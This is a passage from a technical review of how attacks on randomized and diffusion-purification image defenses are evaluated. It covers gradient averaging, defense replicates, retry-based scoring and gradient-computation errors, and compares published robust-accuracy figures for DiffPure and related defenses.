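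| Detection by adding noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

Only the last row compares equal amounts of computation. In the other four, the attack without averaging used less. The most striking case is random resizing and padding, which that attack broke with 200 gradients per image. The fourth defense is deterministic but makes the network's output jump, and the published attack smoothed out the jumps by averaging over noise that the attacker added.

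Gao and colleagues explain that an ordinary attack works on such defenses if it runs for more steps with a smaller step size, because the noise then averages out over the steps. For random crops, they cut the step size by a factor of 100. On other defenses, they also found that attacks using one random draw per step did best with small step sizes, while attacks that averaged several draws did best with larger ones.

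These results show that averaging was not necessary, but it may still have helped. When two attacks both succeed 100% of the time, comparing them can't show which is stronger. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* makes the same point and does not advise evaluators to give up EOT.

### Where averaging wins at equal cost

The same paper also found that averaging helps against randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added and takes a majority vote. The researchers ran targeted attacks on ImageNet with ε = 8/255 and kept the best of several step sizes for each attack.

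When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At 0.5, the noise typically moves a color value by about 128 of the 255 levels, sixteen times as far as the attacker may move it. At this noise level, two attacks that each used 1,000 gradients had different success rates: 100 steps with ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%.

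The convergence formula doesn't predict this gap, since it favors more steps. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* conjectures that averaging lets the attack take larger steps with confidence. The gap may also arise because taking the sign of each draw discards its size. Suppose the slope for some color value is −0.1 on 70% of draws and +1 on the other 30%. The average slope is 0.23, so the attacker should raise the value. A single draw has the wrong sign 70% of the time, so an attack with one draw per step will drift the wrong way however small its steps are. The average of five draws has the right sign 83% of the time, and the average of ten has it 97%.

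The draws in this example are lopsided, while those in the ten-gradient calculation were symmetric. Lopsided gradients could arise when a few noise draws put the image near the decision boundary and the rest leave it far away, but nobody has shown that this caused the 5.5-point gap.

### A defense that resisted the usual EOT attack

Sitawarin and colleagues found a much harder case. After showing that BaRT's evaluation had relied on poor gradients, they tried to build the strongest defense of this type. Their defense picks transformations at random from a set of 33, all differentiable, and applies them in random order. They used an automated search to tune each transformation's frequency and strength, scoring each candidate configuration by its accuracy under a shortened attack.

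On Imagenette, with ε = 16/255, the defended model classified 89.04% of unaltered images correctly. The usual EOT attack, which averages the gradients of separate cross-entropy losses, reduced accuracy to 70.79%. AutoAttack's standard version, with 10 draws per step, reduced it only to 85.46%, and its mode for random defenses, with 20 draws, only to 88.62%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this partly to AutoAttack's habit of stopping at the first misclassification, which may happen by chance when the defense is random.

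Their own attack makes the gradient less noisy in three ways, none of which needs more draws.

The first is a different loss, which averages the logits over the draws and then subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest wrong-class logit. This gives every draw the same weight, avoiding the extra variance that arises when separate cross-entropy losses weight the draws unevenly.

The second comes from research on adversarial examples that transfer between models. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the random defense as a collection of infinitely many networks. The attacker sees only a few of them at each step and hopes that the perturbation will work on the rest. Many image classifiers consist of blocks that add their output to their input, so a gradient can flow back either through a block or around it. The attack halves the part that flows through, which makes the gradients from different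 draws more similar. Three other transfer techniques they tried all weakened the attack.

The third is momentum, which carries over gradients from earlier steps, so the attack averages across steps as well as across random samples. The best amount of momentum varied between settings, so they used AggMo, which keeps several running totals of the gradients, each decaying at a different rate, and follows their average.

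| Attack on the tuned defense, ten draws per step | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|
| Usual EOT | 70.79% |
| New loss and altered backward pass, no momentum | 51% |
| AggMo without the new loss | 23% |
| All three | 6.34% |

The full attack lowers accuracy by 82.7 percentage points and the usual one by 18.3. (The paper's abstract gives these as 83% and 19%.) Momentum lowered accuracy more than any other single change, though more slowly than when combined with the others. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy began to level off, or over 10,000 gradients per image at ten draws per step.

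The formula helps explain why these changes matter so much. Once the noise term dominates, halving it through computation alone takes four times as many gradients, while a change that halves σ has the same effect without extra gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient for different losses and backward passes, and found that the attacks with the lowest variance were also the strongest.

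On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the new attack was only slightly stronger than the usual EOT attack, reducing accuracy to 29.91% rather than 33.83%. Sitawarin and colleagues had noted that some of the transformations work poorly on such small images, which may have limited the search to a milder defense.

### What separates the two kinds of defense

The two groups of results are consistent if the deciding factor is how closely the gradients from different draws agree. Resizing a photograph slightly and padding it with zeros gives the classifier nearly the same picture, so a change that raises the loss on one draw will usually raise it on the next. In the tuned defense, one draw may blur the image and shift its colors, while the next distorts its shape and compresses it. A direction that works for the first may do little for the second, so the attack has to find a weak common direction among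 gradients that differ widely.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also tested a defense made of random transformations on Imagenette. Its version combined at most six transformations, and every run applied the same ones, randomizing only their order and settings. After the researchers trained the classifier on transformed images, a 200-step attack without EOT succeeded nearly every time at ε = 8/255. By contrast, the usual EOT attack on the tuned defense had failed on most images at twice that ε. The networks and step-size rules also differed, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

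An attack's success depends on the classifier's training as well as the amount of randomness. To stay accurate, a classifier behind a random defense has to learn to ignore the randomness, and Gao and colleagues argue that learning to do so makes it easier to attack. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Before the classifier was trained on noisy images, an attack with 100 steps and 20 draws never produced the chosen wrong label, but the classifier was right on only 12.3% of unaltered images, little better than guessing. After training, it was right on 71.1%, and the attack succeeded 18.1% of the time.

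An evaluator usually can't tell in advance which kind of defense they face, but can find out by dividing the same total in several ways. For 2,000 gradients per image, they might try 2,000 steps with one draw, 400 with five, and 100 with twenty, tuning the step size separately for each. If the three do about equally well, sampling noise is probably not the main obstacle, and extra compute should go to a larger total or more restarts. If twenty draws clearly does best, the gradient noise is worth reducing, and trying averaged logits and momentum takes less compute than doubling the draws again.

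## Deciding whether an attack on a random defense succeeded

A longer attack gives a random defense more chances to make a mistake that has nothing to do with the attack. Suppose the classifier gets some image wrong on 10% of the purifier's draws, with or without the perturbation. An evaluator who tests the image with one draw per step and stops at the first error will record a success within 10 steps 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and within 50 steps more than 99% of the time. But if the defense takes a majority vote over 150 draws, about 15 will be wrong, and the vote will almost always be right.

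Measured robust accuracy is normally an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because each failure counted is a real weakness. If chance errors are also counted as failures, measured accuracy can drop below the true value. It also keeps dropping as the evaluator adds steps, just as it would if the attack were getting stronger.

### Screening with 15 draws and confirming with 150

Hill and colleagues avoid the problem because their defended classifier averages logits over infinitely many purifications, so it isn't random. Each image has one fixed set of average logits, and an attack succeeds if they favor a wrong class. The evaluator estimates these averages from a finite number (H_def) of purifications, called defense replicates, so only the estimate varies.

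They argue that earlier evaluations, by both attackers and defenders, used too few draws to judge success. Those evaluations relied on a single draw or on the 10 to 30 draws the attacker had used to estimate the gradient. In their own experiments, the predicted class of many images changed from one batch of about 10 draws to the next, but was consistently correct with about 150 draws.

The number of draws an image needs depends on how close it is to the decision boundary. Suppose its margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one, averages 0.2 and has a standard deviation of 1 across draws. The average is positive, so the defended classifier is right about this image. If the noise is roughly normal, a single draw gives the wrong answer 42% of the time, an average of 15 draws 22% of the time, and an average of 150 draws 0.7% of the time. If the margin averaged 1, an average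 of 15 draws would almost never be wrong.

Hill and colleagues therefore use two stages to check whether an attack succeeded. They first check the 15 purified copies used to compute the gradient. If these suggest success, they run 150 new purifications and count the attack as successful only if those confirm it. The second batch must be new because the first may have suggested success by chance. Before starting the attack, they also run the 150-purification test on the unaltered image. If the image fails, they count it as an error without attacking it.

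If the screen misses an image that the defended classifier gets wrong, the attack continues and screens it again at the next step. False confirmations are more of a problem because they accumulate. If the attack does nothing to the borderline image above, the screen still raises an alarm at 22% of steps, and 0.7% of those alarms pass the second stage. The chance of a false success is then about 7.5% over 50 steps and 79% over 1,000. Hill and colleagues suspected that this leftover randomness caused some of the late breaks in their 1,000-step test.

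### Validating saved images

An evaluator can avoid this accumulation by saving the adversarial image and testing it once, after the attack has finished. In the 2026 evaluation by Du, Hill and colleagues, the attack produces the images, and a separate validation program purifies each one as many times as the evaluator wants. For the energy-based defense, validation takes 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation, so an evaluator can quickly try a different number of defense replicates.

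To see how much the number matters, they ran three trials of a PGD attack on DiffPure using the same 60 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Trial | 1 defense replicate | 30 replicates | 50 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48.33% | 55.00% | 55.00% |
| Second | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% |
| Third | 58.33% | 60.00% | 58.33% |
| Standard deviation | 5.36 points | 2.55 points | 1.67 points |

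The defense kept between 29 and 35 of the 60 images with one replicate, and between 33 and 35 with 50. The standard deviations shrink as expected, though three trials are too few to estimate them precisely. Extra replicates don't reduce the standard error from the choice of images alone, which is about 6.4 points with 60 images.

Averaging over more draws might sound like a favor to the defender, but it can lower robust accuracy as well as raise it. Du and colleagues' results for DiffPure on 510 images show both effects:

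| Attack | 1 defense replicate | 50 replicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.82% | 93.33% |
| BPDA with EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| Exact gradients, ℓ2 0.5 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| Exact gradients, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.53% | 41.76% |

If a defense misclassifies an image on 30% of random draws, the image passes a single-draw test 70% of the time and usually passes a test that averages over draws. At a 70% error rate, it still passes the single-draw test 30% of the time but usually fails the averaged one. A weak attack leaves most of the uncertain images near the lower error rate, while a strong attack pushes more of them toward the higher one.

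Du and colleagues chose 50 replicates to balance stability against computation. Hill and colleagues used 150, but they needed a test that would stay reliable over several hundred attack steps, whereas the validation program tests each saved image once. On the original energy-based model, the older style of attack left 53.5% accuracy with 50 replicates, close to the 54.90% that Hill and colleagues measured with 150.

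### First broken, highest-loss or final image

An attack produces a series of images, and the evaluator has to choose which one to score. The first image that fools the classifier is a worse choice than a later one, because the defense's randomness may have caused the error. Du and colleagues plotted the loss during an attack on one image. The loss leveled off after about 20 steps, and the first misclassified image had a much lower loss than the later ones, so its classification was less stable.

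The highest-loss image is a better choice but still depends partly on luck, since the attacker estimates each loss from a limited number of draws, and the highest of 100 noisy estimates is probably a little too high. Using the final image avoids this bias, although the last step may have made the image less effective. In practice, the choice mattered little. Du and colleagues measured 42.75% robust accuracy for DiffPure with an attack that saved the highest-loss image, and 41.76% with one that saved the final image. The difference is five images in 510, and the attacks also used different step-size rules. For the energy-based defense, robust accuracy was 6.08% with both attacks.

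Counting an attack as successful the first time it breaks the defense can greatly change published results. DiffAttack, an attack that adds extra losses at intermediate stages of the purification, originally reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran it and validated the saved images, accuracy was 55.49% with one defense replicate and 61.57% with 50. They blame validation protocols like DiffAttack's for overstating success. The protocol accounts for the 6-point gap between the last two figures, which come from the same saved images. The 9-point gap between the first two may also reflect a different sample of test images.

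### When one success is enough

All of this assumes that a single lucky success doesn't count, but for some attackers it does. Someone trying to get past a login check needs to succeed only once, even if the same image would fail on the next 149 draws.

Wang, Fu and colleagues call this the resubmit risk, and they account for it when scoring DiffHammer, their selective attack. They purify each image N times, normally ten, and report two figures. Average robustness is the share of all draws that the classifier gets right. Worst-case robustness is the share of images that it gets right on all N draws.

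They also prove that an evaluator who wants to know the risk from M tries should use at least M draws. With fewer, no unbiased estimate exists, and the natural estimate (the observed share of correct draws, raised to the power M) tends to make the defense look too robust. For example, if the classifier gets an image right on 90% of draws, it gets ten draws in a row right 35% of the time. With one draw, the observed share is either 0 or 1, and raising it to the tenth power doesn't change it, so the estimate averages 90%. With five draws, it still averages 63%. An evaluator with ten draws can instead check whether all ten are right, which gives 35% on average.

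It also helps to take more draws than the number of tries being estimated. If an image fails on one of 20 draws, half of the possible sets of ten draws include that failure, so the estimated chance of at least one failure in ten tries is 50%.

Worst-case robustness needs a baseline measured on unaltered images, because the defense also makes errors when nobody attacks it. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's accuracy was 90.98% on average but only 76.56% when all ten draws had to be right, so submitting each image ten times produces at least one error on almost a quarter of them. Under the DiffHammer attack, average accuracy was 42.54% and worst-case accuracy was 22.66%. Comparing 22.66% with 90.98% would attribute to the attack about 14 points of lost accuracy that come from repetition alone.

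### Single draws and majority votes in DiffBreak

Kassis and colleagues agree that purifying the final image only once is a poor test. They add that a login system can lock an account after ten attempts, but a spam or phishing filter usually keeps no record of who submitted what, so an attacker can retry as often as they like. A defense that purifies once per query is therefore reliable only if the chance of error is negligible on every path the purification might take, which they find is rare.

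They propose that the defense instead purify several copies and answer by majority vote, and they score attacks against both versions. The CIFAR-10 figures below use ten draws and ε = 8/255, and the ImageNet figures use eight draws and ε = 4/255. "Exact" means the gradients come from their corrected code. The exact CIFAR-10 rows are the equal-weights results from the earlier comparison with DiffHammer.

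| Purifier, data and classifier | Gradient | Right on every draw | Right by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet | Exact | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | Exact | 21.09% | 32.81% |

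The scoring rule can matter more than the attack. BPDA is much weaker against DiffPure than the exact-gradient attack. Yet BPDA leaves 32.81% accuracy when a single error in ten runs of the defense counts as success, while the exact-gradient attack leaves 39.45% under majority vote. Readers comparing two purification papers should therefore check the scoring rule in each before concluding that one attack is stronger.

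The "right on every draw" column also has a weakness. Kassis and colleagues ran the ten-draw check at every attack step and stopped at the first success, so over 100 steps an image could face up to 1,000 draws. If the defense misclassifies an image on 0.5% of draws and the attack doesn't change that rate, the image would fail at least once in ten draws about 5% of the time, but at least once in 1,000 draws more than 99% of the time. An attacker who found such an error on their own computer would not yet have fooled the real system, which will draw new noise. The 17.19% may therefore be too low as an estimate of what survives ten real tries. Testing the saved images on ten new draws would show whether it is.

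In one experiment, Kassis and colleagues purified the final adversarial image 20 times and counted any error as a success, which left DiffPure with 30.86% accuracy on a smaller classifier. A separate attack on the same classifier, scored with one purification of the final image, left 48.05%. Much of the gap probably comes from giving the first attack 20 chances to succeed, but the attacks also differed. The first took 20 steps with 10 attack replicates, and the second took 10 steps with 128 replicates.

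Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with smooth changes that spread over neighboring pixels, which the purifier's noise hides less well. This attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. It limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, rather than the change to each color value, so the result is not evidence against a claim of robustness at 8/255.

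### The case against randomness

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a defender might do better to remove the randomness, because retries are so damaging. They call the problem the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker in their threat model repeatedly submits the same input and needs to see only the predicted label.

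If a random classifier is right about an input with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which shrinks with every try unless p is 1. If the defender instead uses the same random numbers for every query, the classifier is either always right about that input or always wrong. It is then right with probability p over the possible choices of random numbers, however many times the attacker queries it.

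One test of randomized smoothing simulated repeated queries by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into majority votes. The random version of the defense did worse than the fixed one against a persistent attacker, even with 100 copies per vote.

The argument applies to an attacker who resubmits an identical image. If the noise is fixed, an attacker could still recover some of the advantage by changing a few pixels between tries, in the hope that the purifier responds differently. A white-box attacker who knows the fixed noise can also tailor the perturbation to it.

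Lucas and colleagues studied that second risk by attacking fixed versions of three defenses. The fixed and random versions were about equally robust for randomized smoothing with at least five copies and for an earlier energy-based defense. DiffPure, however, kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise but 67% with one fixed noise pattern. It kept 83% with two alternating patterns and did as well with three as with fresh noise.

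They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, since the fixed version keeps 76% of it. But a loss of 21 points is substantial, and the attack was weak by later standards: the best exact-gradient attacks leave about 42%. Alternating among three patterns did as well as fresh noise, but this may mean only that the attack failed to exploit the patterns, since an attacker who knows about them can average over exactly those three. The experiment can't show how fixed and random versions would compare under a strong attack.

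The second half of their argument, that randomness makes defenses harder to evaluate, is stronger. Noise makes it hard to check whether the loss surface is smooth, weakens the black-box attacks that might expose gradient masking, and requires evaluators to build a special attack for each kind of randomness. It would also spoil a test that works on deterministic defenses, in which the evaluator searches a slice of the input space with one to six dimensions using a grid and checks whether PGD finds the same adversarial examples within the slice.

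Lucas and colleagues tried a grid search on the defense that keeps only a network's largest activations. Of the images that any search method showed to be vulnerable, the grid found 95%, while PGD found 63% from one start and 91% from 20. On an undefended network, PGD found 92% from one start and 100% from ten, so the defense was making adversarial examples harder to find by following the gradient. For random defenses, they recommend that designers also publish and test a deterministic version. A drawback is that randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee when the noise is fixed, because the guarantee depends on fresh random samples.

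### Matching the score to the deployment

The right score depends on how the defense answers a query and how many tries an attacker gets. For each of three images, the table shows the probability that a defense gets every answer right. The images differ in how often a single draw gives the wrong answer. The draws are independent, and the majority vote uses 151 copies to avoid ties.

| How the defense answers | Tries | 0.1% error per draw | 10% error per draw | 45% error per draw |
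|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per query | 1 | 99.9% | 90% | 55% |
| One draw per query | 10 | 99% | 35% | 0.3% |
| One draw per query | 1,000 | 37% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Majority of 151 draws | 1 | about 100% | about 100% | 89% |
| Majority of 151 draws | 10 | about 100% | about 100% | 32% |
| Majority of 151 draws | 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | about 0% |

For a defense that purifies once and allows one try, the first row applies, and the evaluator should report average robustness over many draws of each saved image. Every image has the same weight in this average, so a few fragile images can't dominate it, contrary to what Kassis and colleagues argue. The average doesn't show how errors are distributed across images, however. A defense that always fails on half the images and one that fails half the time on every image both score 50%, but after ten tries the first still scores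 50% and the second about 0.1%.

DiffPure is designed to purify each input once, so scoring it with 50 replicates evaluates a different defense that takes much more compute. Nie and colleagues measured 10.56 seconds per purification, so a vote over 151 copies would take more than 26 minutes if the copies ran one at a time.

If the defense pools its draws, the evaluator should pool them the same way, because averaging logits and taking a majority vote can give different answers. Three draws with margins of 1, 1 and −4 give the correct class by majority vote but a wrong class when averaged, because the one large negative margin outweighs the two small positive ones. The evaluator also has to pool as many draws as the deployed system will, since a vote over 10 draws is less stable than one over 150.

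If an attacker has unlimited retries, a defense holds on an image only if its chance of misclassifying that image is practically zero, and no finite number of draws can confirm that. Even after 1,000 draws without an error, the error rate on that image could still be about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The figure to report is therefore accuracy after a stated number of tries.

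The number of tries, unlike the attack budget, belongs in the threat model because a defender can limit how often an attacker submits an image to the real system, for example by locking an account. Pooling lets the defender allow more tries, but as the last column of the table shows, a limit is still needed when an attack has brought an image close to the boundary.

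## Gradient errors that a larger budget cannot repair

Averaging more random draws makes a gradient estimate less noisy, but it can't remove an error that every draw shares. Suppose that, for one color value, the gradient method is wrong by b on average (its bias) and its result has a standard deviation of σ from draw to draw. The average of H_adv draws then has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/H_adv

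More draws shrink only the second term, the sampling noise. In the earlier example, the true gradient was 0.2 and σ was 1. If the method has a bias of −0.3, its draws average −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

| Attack replicates (H_adv) | Chance of the right sign, no bias | Chance of the right sign, bias of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 46% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 20 | 81% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 16% |

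Because of the bias, extra draws make the attack more consistently wrong. More steps don't help if the bias stays the same from step to step, and a restart only changes where the attack begins. A bias of −0.1 would do much less harm because the average would still be positive, and PGD uses only the sign. A biased gradient can therefore still give a strong attack, so evaluators have to find out how much the bias weakens it.

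### Four ways to differentiate a long purification

If a purifier takes K steps, the chain rule gives the gradient at the input as

∇ₓ L = J₀ᵀ J₁ᵀ ⋯ J_{K−1}ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y)

Here u is the cleaned image and Jₖ is the Jacobian of one purification step. K is 100 for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for the energy-based defense. (DiffPure also adds noise before the first step, but this only rescales the gradient, which makes no difference to PGD.)

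Identity BPDA replaces the whole product with the identity. It needs no backward pass through the purifier, or memory for one, but it ignores how the purifier transforms changes in the input, so it is a poor attack on DiffPure. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports that DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports 81.40%.

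Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method in DiffPure's original evaluation. This method treats purification as a continuous process in time and derives a second equation for how the gradient changes during it. A numerical solver starts at the cleaned image and runs this equation backward, recomputing the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact if the solver's steps are infinitely small. With steps of ordinary size, the recomputed images can differ from those in the forward pass, which introduces errors into the gradient.

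Suppose a process shrinks a number by 10% at each step, so that 1 becomes 0.9. A simple solver running backward adds 10% of 0.9, which gives 0.99 instead of 1. After 100 steps forward and 100 steps back, the number is 0.37. With ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, it returns to 0.90. In a purifier, such a solver would compute part of the gradient at images that the purifier never produced.

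Lee and Kim found that switching from adjoint to direct gradients reversed the verdict on SODEF, a defense that does not use a diffusion model. Without SODEF, the classifier kept 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF, it kept 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, about 4 points more than with no defense. When the attack differentiated the defense directly, which made it stronger, accuracy fell to 49.28%, about 4 points less than with no defense.

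Lee and Kim's surrogate process computes gradients through a shorter version of the purifier. DiffPure removes its noise in 100 steps of 0.001, but a diffusion model could remove the same amount in ten steps of 0.01, for example. Ordinary differentiation can handle ten steps. The attacker uses the short version to build the adversarial image, then tests it on the full defense. The gradient is exact only for the short version, but the two are similar enough for the attack to work well. Against GDMP, which steers its output toward the input, accuracy was 75.59% under identity BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate process.

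Checkpointing computes the exact gradient with less memory but more computation time. The attacker runs the purifier forward, saving only the image after each step and the noise used in it. The attacker then works backward through the steps, and for each one reruns it from its saved image, differentiates it, multiplies the result into the running gradient and discards everything else. For all 1,500 steps of the energy-based defense, one CIFAR-10 image needs only about 18 MB for the intermediate images and the same amount for the noise.

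Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe their attack as the first to use checkpointing against diffusion purifiers. In their memory test, with 16 images at a time, ordinary differentiation could not reach 30 diffusion steps, while checkpointing handled 1,000 with almost constant memory. Du and colleagues found that checkpointing roughly doubles the running time, because every step runs twice, and that its gradients match those from ordinary differentiation to within about one part in a million.

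The table summarizes the four methods. The times are those that Du and colleagues measured for attacks on DiffPure with the same hardware.

| Method | Source of error | Memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity BPDA | Ignores the purifier's derivatives | Classifier only | Not given |
| Adjoint | Solver error on the way back | Nearly constant | 23 minutes |
| Surrogate | Differentiates a shorter purifier | Grows with the number of surrogate steps | About 4 minutes |
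| Checkpointing | Rounding only, if the code is right | One step, plus the saved images | 18 minutes |

The adjoint method was both slower and less accurate than checkpointing here. Of the three more elaborate methods, only the surrogate saves much time, which may justify using it for a first test.

### When the recomputation is wrong

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the second run of each step reproduces the first. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers and found several ways the code broke this condition or left out part of the gradient.

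One gradient error comes from rounding the time, which a diffusion network takes as an input to indicate how much noise remains. A widely used solver library stores the time in one number format. Checkpointing code that uses another format rounds the time slightly differently, and the discrepancies build up over the steps. On one CIFAR-10 image, the difference between the faulty and corrected gradients was more than 90% as long as the corrected gradient once the purifier's noise level reached 0.03, and 100% as long at DiffPure's level of 0.1.

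The 100% figure could arise because the faulty gradient had shrunk to almost nothing while keeping its direction, in which case PGD would take exactly the same step as with the correct gradient. The figure therefore doesn't establish Kassis and colleagues' interpretation that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one. The share of color values for which the gradient has the wrong sign would measure the damage better.

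Another fault affects purifiers such as GDMP that use the original input as a guide. These purifiers clean the input and also use it to steer each cleaning step, so the input affects the result through two routes. Earlier code computed gradients through only the first. The steering is often itself a gradient, so the second route needs second derivatives, which standard software discards by default. On one image purified with GDMP, the missing part was far larger than the correct gradient.

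This comparison probably exaggerates the practical harm for GDMP, because the surrogate attack that reduced its robust accuracy to 24.06% also lacked these terms, according to Kassis and colleagues. Their own attack, with the terms included, left 19.53% when each final image was purified once. The omission matters much more for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The missing terms carry the only gradient path back to the input, so an attack without them has no useful gradient at any step count. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Against an attack with the missing terms restored and 128 replicates, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified 25.78% of images correctly.

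DiffHammer, the attack that selects random draws, has a faulty surrogate. According to Kassis and colleagues, it ran the purifier in steps of 0.01 and saved the intermediate images, but then computed derivatives at those images for steps of 0.02. The resulting gradient was wrong for both step sizes, and its error was about as large as the correct gradient.

Other discrepancies do little harm. Graphics software may use a different routine for the same calculation on the second run, but in one case this changed the gradient by less than 0.01%. Failing to reproduce the noise also matters little in an unguided purifier, because each step adds its noise after the network runs. The noise therefore doesn't affect that step's derivative as long as the saved image is correct.

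The cleanest test of these corrections uses the attack budget from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). That paper's attack on DiffPure left 56.25% accuracy, counting an attack as successful if any of 20 purifications of the final image was misclassified. Kassis and colleagues used the same settings with their own gradient code and got the 30.86% described earlier. The test images may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

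Correct gradients can also make a more elaborate attack unnecessary. DiffAttack adds a loss that pushes each partly cleaned image away from the equally noisy image that DiffPure produced while adding noise. Kang and colleagues introduced this loss because they expected the classifier's gradient to vanish or explode over the many cleaning steps. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt the attack with exact gradients and compared it with an ordinary attack under majority vote. On DiffPure with CIFAR-10, both attacks left robust accuracy at 39.45%. On ImageNet with a DeiT-S classifier, the extra loss made the attack weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 42.21% instead of 32.81%. On GDMP, the extra loss made the attack slightly stronger, by six images out of 256.

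### DiffPure's falling score

All the figures in this table are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 replicates | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |
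| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Adjoint, with an extra loss | DiffAttack | 46.88% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Surrogate | Lee and Kim's method | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 replicates | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 replicates | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Surrogate | PGD, 20 replicates | 50.59% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | PGD, 100 steps, 20 replicates | 41.76% |

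Changing the gradient from adjoint to surrogate lowered accuracy by 27.5 points in Lee and Kim's PGD attack. PGD outperformed AutoAttack only with surrogate gradients, where it lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points more. With adjoint gradients, it did no better than Nie and colleagues' original AutoAttack evaluation.

Li and colleagues then checked whether a larger budget would lower accuracy further. Doubling the replicates to 40 left accuracy at 45.64%, and doubling the attack steps to 400 left it at 46.16%. Both changes in accuracy are smaller than the standard deviation across their three runs, which was about 1.3 points. By contrast, replacing identity BPDA with the exact gradient had lowered accuracy by more than 35 points. Even the smaller budget of 200 attack steps, 20 replicates and 100 purification steps took 400,000 runs of the diffusion network per image, not counting the reruns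 that checkpointing requires.

The results in the last few rows differ less than they appear to. Du and colleagues' 41.76% pools 50 purifications of each image, while a single purification gives 43.53%. Li and colleagues compare their result with Nie and colleagues' 71.29%, which is for a larger classifier. Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, so their standard error is about 3 points. After accounting for these differences, the three evaluations with exact gradients roughly agree.

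Groups that tried both the surrogate and the exact gradient found the exact gradient stronger, by 5 points in Li and colleagues' tests and 9 in Du and colleagues'. Kassis and colleagues found a gap of 4 points under majority vote. Lee and Kim's 46.84% can make the surrogate seem as good as the exact gradient, but only by comparing results from different evaluations.

DiffAttack's 46.88% is also less reliable than it looks. Kang and colleagues describe checkpointing as part of their method, but both later groups concluded that their attack on DiffPure still used adjoint gradients. The figure rose to 61.57% when Du and colleagues reran the attack and validated its saved images.

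They validated images from the original adjoint attack in the same way and got 91.67% accuracy, compared with 93.33% without an attack. That makes the adjoint attack look nearly useless, but the test was small. Their table lists 100 images, but neither percentage is possible with 100, and both fit 60. They don't explain why 91.67% is so much higher than the 70.64% in the original evaluation.

On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the advantage of exact gradients over DiffAttack is less consistent. Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier and 44.39% with a WideResNet-50-2. DiffAttack lowered these to 28.13% and 31.25%. Du and colleagues, using exact gradients, 50 steps and 100 images, got 22% and 34%. The standard error with 100 images is more than 4 points, so the 34% result doesn't show that DiffAttack is stronger on the WideResNet-50-2.

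#### Does the long chain make DiffPure robust?

Li and colleagues also shortened the purifier itself. They used DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model that adds no new noise during cleaning and can skip most of the steps. Cutting the cleaning from 100 steps to one left the defense's accuracy under their attack almost unchanged (41.21% with 100 steps, 41.41% with one) and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points, to 91.80%.

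The 99 extra steps therefore added no measurable robustness in this version, although they made the gradient much harder to compute. Evaluators can run a similar check by building a short version of a purifier, attacking it with ordinary differentiation and comparing its score with the full version's. If the long version seems far more robust, a gradient error is a likely cause.

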